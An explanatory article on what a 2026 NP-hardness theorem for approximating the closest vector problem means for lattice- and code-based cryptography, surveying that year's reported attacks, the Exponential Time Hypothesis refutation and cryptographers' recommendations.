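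Designers therefore choose key sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks require. ML-KEM-512, for instance, is meant to be at least as hard to break as finding a 128-bit AES key by exhaustive search. Most such estimates come from the running times of the fastest known algorithms for exact or nearly exact SVP, according to *Improved Hardness of BDD and SVP Under Gap-(S)ETH* (Bennett, Peikert and Tang, 2021). An attacker needs only an approximate answer, but practical attacks find it by solving SVP almost exactly in many smaller lattices. NP-hardness theorems do not provide the running times needed for these estimates.

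Bennett and colleagues sought stronger guarantees. They proved, for example, that some versions of bounded distance decoding take exponential time in the rank if a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. OpenAI has since refuted the basic hypothesis, that 3SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables, so the stronger form is also false. The conditional theorems remain correct but no longer give a reason to expect exponential running times. NP-hardness is unaffected, but it rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, and only if P and NP are different.

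OpenAI's theorem has not changed any standard or parameter set. It contains no attack, so it gives no reason to make keys longer, and it provides no estimate that would justify making them shorter. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported faster adoption of NIST's existing post-quantum standards.

### Peikert's assessment

Peikert has given the most detailed public assessment of what the theorem means for cryptography. He called the theorem purely a result in computational complexity. When Deirdre Connolly asked on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever whether a larger approximation factor would allow more efficient schemes, he replied that for CVP "crypto is not in this regime at all".

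Another host, David Adrian, suggested that hardness at larger factors might still make people feel better about lattice problems in general. Peikert agreed, but called this "kind of a vibes thing" and not a formal result. He reasoned that SVP and similar problems support cryptography at factors such as $n$, $n^{1.5}$ and $n^2$, which do not seem far from the range where CVP is now NP-hard, while the best polynomial-time algorithms reach only nearly exponential factors. He concluded that the problems are probably hard at small polynomial factors, and that the theorem should make people a little more confident in them.

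The approximation factors at rank 1,000 seem to support him. On a logarithmic scale, the factors used in cryptography are much closer to 30, where CVP is NP-hard, than to $10^{100}$, where a fast algorithm exists.

### Does hardness below √n suggest hardness above it?

A proof that a problem is NP-hard at one approximation factor does not mean that it is also hard at slightly larger factors. The nearest codeword problem, for example, goes from NP-hard to easy within a factor of $n^\epsilon$, for any fixed $\epsilon > 0$.

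Lattice problems also change at $\sqrt n$, because from there on both YES and NO answers have short certificates. Some problems with this property, such as testing whether a number is prime and solving systems of linear inequalities, have fast algorithms. Factoring whole numbers, expressed as a yes/no problem, has the property too. It has no known fast algorithm on ordinary computers, but Peter Shor found a fast quantum one in 1994. This matters for schemes designed to withstand quantum computers. Most theorists doubt that quantum computers can solve NP-hard problems quickly, so NP-hardness is some evidence of quantum resistance, but that evidence does not extend to factors above $\sqrt n$.

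The stronger part of Peikert's argument is therefore the lack of good algorithms, which was known before the theorem. No published classical or quantum algorithm that has survived scrutiny achieves a polynomial approximation factor in polynomial time for general lattices.

The theorem limits one argument for pessimism, that attacks on lattice problems can keep being improved to reach smaller approximation factors. In 2024, Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems at a factor of about $n^{4.5}$. Aaronson wrote in *That IACR preprint* that the algorithm, if correct, would not quite break the main lattice schemes but would leave them exposed to "a mere further polynomial improvement in the approximation factor". The algorithm contained an error. Peikert said of such claims on the podcast that an attack that worked at $n^3$ could probably be pushed to $n^2$, then to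 $n$ and to $\sqrt n$. By the theorem, an attack on CVP at a factor clearly below $\sqrt n$ would solve an NP-hard problem, so there is good reason to think that the improvements would have to stop.

Even if P and NP are different and every theorem about CVP at factors below $\sqrt n$ is correct, there could still be a fast algorithm for SVP at a small enough polynomial factor to break LWE encryption. Bennett and colleagues cite a reduction from bounded distance decoding to SVP that connects the two problems. If the target is promised to lie within a fraction $\alpha$ of the lattice's minimum distance, the reduction requires solving SVP to within a factor of about $1/\alpha$.

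### What a proof of security would require

In 2021, Bennett and colleagues wrote that proving SVP hard at a sufficiently large polynomial factor "would imply the provable security of lattice-based cryptography". Proving that bounded distance decoding is hard at sufficiently small distances would have the same effect. They thought both proofs were far out of reach of known techniques.

OpenAI's theorem establishes hardness at a polynomial factor, but for CVP rather than GapSVP, and even Song's improved factor is too small for cryptography. Bennett and colleagues used "hard" to mean that no efficient algorithm exists, which is different from being NP-hard. GapSVP is in NP, so an unconditional proof of its hardness at the required factors would also prove that P and NP are different. An NP-hardness reduction is not a realistic alternative at those factors. For now, the security of lattice cryptography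 depends on the assumption that these problems are hard.

A commentary in AI Frontiers is much more pessimistic about such assumptions than Peikert is. It argues that public-key encryption depends on a small number of highly structured problems, and that AI could find fast algorithms for them because a successful attack is easy to check. The commentary offers no evidence that lattice problems are easy at the approximation factors used in cryptography, but the theorem does not rule out a fast algorithm at those factors.

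The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers that includes Peikert, has since assessed lattice schemes without relying on the theorem. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) expresses more confidence in unstructured lattices, based on Anthropic's failure to find better attacks and its other theoretical results.

### Code-based encryption

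Some post-quantum schemes use error-correcting codes instead of lattices. In the oldest, which Robert McEliece proposed in 1978, the sender encodes a message and adds errors that only the recipient can remove efficiently. Song's hardness factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ for the nearest codeword problem might therefore seem more directly relevant to encryption than the lattice result.

The large factor does not help in practice. The smallest version of Classic McEliece, the modern form of the scheme, uses codewords of 3,488 bits and adds 64 errors. A codeword can differ from the received word in at most 3,488 places, which is 54.5 times the number of errors. At any larger factor, every codeword is an acceptable answer, so the approximate problem is trivial for these ciphertexts. Song's factor at this length would be about 1,500 with $\epsilon = 0.1$. An attacker on McEliece has to find the exact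 error pattern, and theorists have known since 1978 that exact decoding is NP-hard for arbitrary codes.

McEliece keys also come from a special family called Goppa codes, disguised to look random. In August 2026, the same month as the theorem, researchers published a much faster method for telling these keys from random ones. Peikert said on the podcast *Security Cryptography Whatever* that its running time grows roughly like $n^{\log n}$, and he recalled an estimate of about $2^{115}$ operations for actual parameters. The researchers could also use the method to decrypt messages, although this relied on unproved assumptions.

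AI Frontiers describes the attack as finding the secret key with less computation than NIST's security thresholds require. But Peikert, whose account is more detailed, said the researchers expected their ideas to apply to key recovery and had left it for later work. In either case the attack is compatible with Song's theorem, because it exploits the structure of Goppa codes, while the theorem concerns arbitrary codes. Peikert added that attackers had broken almost all the more efficient variants of McEliece over the years, and that he had never heard a good explanation of why the original survived.

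## Do the attacks on lattice problems reported in 2026 contradict the theorem?

The attacks do not contradict the theorem. The theorem is that a reduction exists, which would remain true even if someone found a very fast algorithm for the closest vector problem. An algorithm that worked for every lattice and every target, at a factor clearly below $\sqrt n$, in polynomial time on an ordinary computer, would prove that P equals NP. If it needed a quantum computer, it would show that quantum computers can solve every problem in NP quickly. Few theorists expect either result.

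In 2026, nobody reported a polynomial-time algorithm for the worst instances at the approximation factor the theorem covers. The theorem proves NP-hardness only for those instances at that factor, so fast algorithms could still exist for random lattices, structured lattices or larger factors. Large speed-ups on the worst instances are also compatible with the theorem, provided the running time stays above polynomial.

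### HAWK

On 28 July, four days before OpenAI released the theorem, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme in the third round of NIST's competition for additional post-quantum signatures. Anthropic researchers had found the attack using the model Claude Mythos Preview. It affected no production system.

HAWK relies on the lattice isomorphism problem, which asks for the rotation that turns one given lattice into another. Its public key describes a rotated copy of $\mathbb{Z}^n$, the grid of points with whole-number coordinates in $n$ dimensions. Anyone who can undo the rotation can find closest points by rounding. An attacker therefore only has to recover the rotation of this particular lattice, which may be much easier than solving CVP for arbitrary lattices.

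Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, proved that an attacker can recover a HAWK key by solving exact SVP a polynomial number of times in dimension $n/2 + 1$, where $n$ is the number of coefficients in each of the scheme's polynomials. For HAWK-512, that dimension is 257. HAWK's designers confirmed that the attack roughly halves the size of the lattices in which an attacker must solve SVP, and they withdrew the scheme from the competition on 29 July (The Hacker News, 2026).

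The attack still takes exponential time, but halving the dimension reduces that time to roughly its square root, so a key that should have withstood $2^{128}$ operations would withstand only about $2^{64}$. Anthropic noted that doubling the key size would restore the original level of security but remove many of the reasons for choosing HAWK. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University (2026) that the team had wanted to explore "a completely new direction".

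The proof by Straznickas and Weis reduces breaking HAWK to solving SVP. An attacker must still solve SVP, and the proof does not make SVP or CVP easier. ML-KEM and ML-DSA do not rely on the lattice isomorphism problem.

### Faster algorithms for exact SVP

In August, three groups posted papers within about three days of one another, lowering the proven running time for exact SVP from about $2^n$, a bound dating from 2015, to about $2^{0.7n}$. On Security Cryptography Whatever, Peikert said all three papers use the same basic technique. Some acknowledge help from AI and others do not mention it, but he thought AI had clearly contributed.

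"Proven" means that the algorithm is guaranteed to find the shortest vector of every lattice within the stated time. Attackers do not need a guarantee. They use faster algorithms that work well in practice but whose analysis depends on unproved assumptions about how lattice vectors behave. Aggarwal, Gupta and Morolia (2025), in *Mind the Gap?*, review the earlier algorithms and estimate that breaking the weakest lattice schemes then being standardised would require solving SVP in roughly 400 dimensions. At that rank, ignoring smaller terms, the running times compare as follows:

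| Algorithm | Running time | At rank 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, proven, 2015 | $2^n$ | $2^{400}$ |
| Exact, proven, quantum | $2^{0.835n}$ | $2^{334}$ |
| Exact, proven, August 2026 | about $2^{0.7n}$ | about $2^{280}$ |
| Within a constant factor, proven | $2^{n/2}$ | $2^{200}$ |
| Best heuristic method on ordinary computers | about $2^{0.292n}$ | about $2^{117}$ |

The new algorithms greatly improve on the old guarantee, but they are still far slower than the heuristic method designers already account for, so Peikert expected no change in security estimates.

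The attacks are also compatible with the NP-hardness of exact SVP, which Wan had proved in March. The new running time of $2^{0.7n}$ and the earlier one of $2^n$ both eventually exceed every polynomial. Adding ten dimensions multiplies the first by 128 and the second by 1,024.

### The dihedral coset claim

A more alarming claim came in early August, when Daniel Simon announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. Simon's quantum algorithm from the 1990s helped inspire Peter Shor's factoring method.

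The dihedral coset problem is to find a hidden number $s$ from many quantum states. Each state combines two numbers, a random $x$ and $x+s$, with addition modulo a fixed $N$. For example, with $N = 11$ and $s = 4$, one state might combine 3 and 7, and another 9 and 2. Measuring a state directly gives only one of its two numbers, and because $x$ is random, nothing about $s$ can be learned from that number alone. The problem is named after the dihedral group, the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon.

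Regev showed in the early 2000s that a suitable algorithm for this problem would yield a fast quantum algorithm for unique SVP at a polynomial factor. Weiqiang Wen and Jinwei Zheng brought the subject closer to the NIST standards by proving that Module-LWE is equivalent, for quantum computers, to a new structured variant of the problem. *A Peer-Reviewed CRYPTO 2026 Paper* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) stresses that Wen and Zheng's paper had passed peer review but contained no attack, while Simon's was unverified and its proofs were only sketches.

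Simon's claim has not held up. Critics questioned a substitution in one of his lemmas, but a revised version left it unchanged and still labelled four of the five proofs as sketches. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry then proved a theorem that rules out his approach. They knew of no repair that would meaningfully avoid this result, but they did not claim that none exists. The notes to the Security Cryptography Whatever episode describe the algorithm as apparently "busted". Simon responded in October with a note and another revision, but Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry have not withdrawn their theorem.

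A correct algorithm would not have conflicted with the hardness of CVP. Regev's connection leads to unique SVP at a factor above $\sqrt n$, and the algorithm would have needed a quantum computer. The algorithm could still have been disastrous for lattice encryption, which uses factors in that range.

### Anthropic's quantum algorithm for module lattices

The most important of the year's attacks came on 30 November, when Anthropic published four papers on lattices. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that the release followed a weekend of speculation that an AI laboratory had broken widely used encryption. Anthropic had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November.

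An internal research version of Claude discovered the results, and AI models also wrote Lean proofs of all 132 main theorems. 每日天使 lists the papers' contents and lengths:

| Subject | Pages | Main theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum algorithms for integral lattices and module lattices | 283 | 81 |
| Reductions from finding short vectors to SIS, SIVP, LWE and GapSVP | 114 | 24 |
| Quantum equivalence of SIVP and LWE with small errors | 95 | 19 |
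| Public-key encryption from GapSVP within a factor of about $n$ | 49 | 8 |

Only the longest paper contains an attack. Its algorithm works on module lattices built from polynomials modulo $y^d+1$, where the degree $d$ is a power of two. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices of this type with $d = 256$. In both, the number of polynomial components, $k$, increases with the security level. In ML-KEM-512, $k$ is 2.

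According to CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, the running time is

$$d^{\,\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log d},$$

apart from polynomial factors, where $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ stands for some fixed polynomial in $k$. If $k$ stays fixed, this is quasi-polynomial in $d$, much less than exponential. The function $d^{\log_2 d}$ illustrates the difference. It equals $2^{64}$ at degree 256, $2^{81}$ at degree 512 and $2^{100}$ at degree 1,024. An exponential function that also starts at $2^{64}$, such as $2^{d/4}$, reaches $2^{128}$ and then $2^{256}$. Designers who tried to strengthen a scheme by raising $d$ would therefore gain much less security against quantum computers than they had expected.

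These figures illustrate only the growth with $d$ and are not estimates of the total computation the algorithm needs, which is vastly greater. CIRG used AI models to help optimise the attack and found that, even under assumptions that favour the attacker, $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best previously known attacks need far less computation but are still impractical. 每日天使 reported that Cloudflare estimated the new algorithm would also need at least billions of logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer.

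The dependence on $k$ matters because the standards reach higher security levels by raising $k$ and keeping $d$ fixed. Before the paper was out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured problems Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could "no longer be considered quantumly hard". After reading the paper, he added that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, and that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that part (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

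Aaronson and the review group both expect improvements of some kind, but the group left open whether these would make actual keys easier to break. Ryan recommended reassessing the standards' key strengths in light of the result, but thought sorting out its implications would take weeks or months. Anthropic said the algorithm had reduced its long-term confidence in structured lattices, although it still ranked ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

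The algorithm can approximate closest vectors, so it is closer to the subject of OpenAI's theorem than any other attack of the year. But it needs the algebraic structure of module lattices, which the lattices in OpenAI's and Song's reductions lack, so it cannot be applied to the output of those reductions to solve 3SAT. It also gives only approximate answers. Liu, Feng and Pan had shown that exact CVP is NP-complete for some ideal lattices over these same rings, so extending the algorithm to exact answers would give a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for every problem in NP.

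### The three papers on unstructured lattices

Anthropic's other papers strengthen the case for lattices without algebraic symmetry by extending the worst-case reductions of Ajtai and Regev. Regev's reduction to LWE covers GapSVP and SIVP (finding $n$ independent short vectors). Anthropic's 114-page paper adds the problem of finding a single vector that is nearly as short as possible.

A solution to SIVP does not always include such a vector. For example, in the lattice generated by (1, 0) and (0, 100), the vectors (0, 100) and (1, 100) are independent, and the longer one is almost as short as SIVP allows. Yet each is about 100 times as long as the shortest vector, (1, 0). With the new reductions, someone who could solve random SIS instances could find a nearly shortest vector in any lattice, and someone who could solve random LWE instances could do so with a quantum computer.

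The 95-page paper proves that SIVP and LWE with small errors are equivalent for quantum computers, so a fast quantum algorithm for either problem would give one for the other. Together with the new encryption scheme from GapSVP, these results make a successful attack on unstructured LWE less plausible, because such an attack would have broader consequences. But the approximation factors in these results are still too large to connect OpenAI's theorem to encryption.

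Anthropic also reported that it had failed to find a better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, or a better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG regarded this as meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices. The strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly Anthropic looked, and CIRG asked AI laboratories to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.

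### What the review group recommended

The Cryptography Incident Review Group consists of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. Its main advice on 30 November was to continue the transition to post-quantum encryption. Delay would prolong the use of older systems, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than Anthropic's algorithm requires.

The group gave four further recommendations to those who build or standardise encryption:

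- Organisations that adopt the current NIST standards should choose the highest security level that each application can support. Higher levels have a larger $k$, on which the cost of the new attack depends heavily.
- They should consider hybrids, which combine schemes resting on different mathematics. In a well-designed hybrid, an attacker has to break every component.
- They should build systems in which they can replace a single scheme quickly.
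- NIST and other bodies should give priority to standardising more public-key schemes of diverse designs, even if these are less efficient.

NIST has already selected one alternative to lattices, the code-based scheme HQC, as a backup. Aaronson criticised the earlier choice of structured lattices. He recalled asking in 2022 why standards bodies did not accept larger keys in exchange for a problem with less structure to exploit, and never getting an answer that fully satisfied him.

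Ryan advised organisations already using ML-KEM or ML-DSA to do nothing immediately. A hurried change of keys or algorithms could introduce mistakes, which he considered a greater danger to confidentiality than the new algorithm.

### The weaknesses announced on 5 December

Five days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not identify the affected systems or publish their methods. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, which on 2 December called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography.

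OpenAI and Anthropic said that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They also said that the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers and that the new standards use different mathematics, which suggests that the problem lies in the older systems the standards are meant to replace. Both companies intend to complete their own migration in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

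Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe is imminent. Outsiders cannot check this while the details remain secret. As the companies describe them, however, the findings give no reason to doubt that lattice problems are hard, and they make the reliability of the lattice standards more important because more systems will soon depend on those standards.

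### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A result about logical formulas weakened the theory of lattice hardness more than any of these attacks did. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the assumption that there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3SAT needs at least $2^{cv}$ steps on some formulas with $v$ variables. It is stronger than P ≠ NP, which would still allow an algorithm that takes $2^{\sqrt v}$ steps.

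On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3SAT therefore has an algorithm that runs in time $2^{o(v)}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than $v$. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof and that researchers found simpler proofs within days.

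Theorists had proved that lattice problems take exponential time if ETH holds. Aggarwal and colleagues, for example, turned formulas into lattices whose rank is proportional to the number of variables. They showed that, under ETH, approximating CVP within some constant factor above 1 takes time exponential in the rank. They proved similar results for SVP in $\ell_p$ norms with $p > 2$ and for some versions of bounded distance decoding. With ETH refuted, these bounds no longer rule out faster algorithms. They listed no such bound for approximate SVP in the Euclidean norm, so the refutation removed none for that problem.

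Losing a lower bound on a lattice problem does not by itself give a faster algorithm for it. Using a fast 3SAT algorithm on a lattice problem requires translating the problem into a formula. If a lattice of rank $n$ produces a formula with $n^2$ variables, an algorithm that takes $2^{v/\log v}$ steps on formulas with $v$ variables needs about $2^{n^2/(2\log n)}$ steps, which is more than the $2^n$ steps of an already known algorithm.

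For structured lattices, however, the refutation has led to attacks. CIRG mentions recent ones that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time, and distinguishes them from Anthropic's quantum algorithm. It does not estimate the computing resources they would need at real key sizes. Even a modest reduction in the exponent could matter a great deal in principle. Aggarwal and colleagues warned in 2025 that an algorithm taking $2^{n/\log n}$ steps would break the weakest schemes in practice. At rank 400, with base-2 logarithms, that is only about $2^{46}$ steps. But a subexponential algorithm can have constants so large that it is useless at this size, so the existence of one does not by itself show that a key is in danger.

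The W[1]-hardness results of Hirahara and colleagues rest on the assumption that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. ETH implies this assumption and was one of the main reasons to believe it. Refuting ETH removes that reason but does not disprove the assumption.

OpenAI's theorem about CVP still applies because it assumes only P ≠ NP. A 3SAT algorithm that takes $2^{v/\log v}$ steps does not contradict that assumption, since its running time is still far from polynomial.

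The theorem never gave strong bounds on running time. Its reduction turns a formula of size $N$ into a lattice of rank about $N^{401}$. Even if ETH had been true, this would have implied only that CVP at factor $n^{1/400}$ takes roughly $2^{n^{1/401}}$ steps, and that exponent grows extremely slowly. Aggarwal and colleagues obtained a truly exponential bound because their reduction produces much smaller lattices, but their bound holds only for a constant approximation factor.
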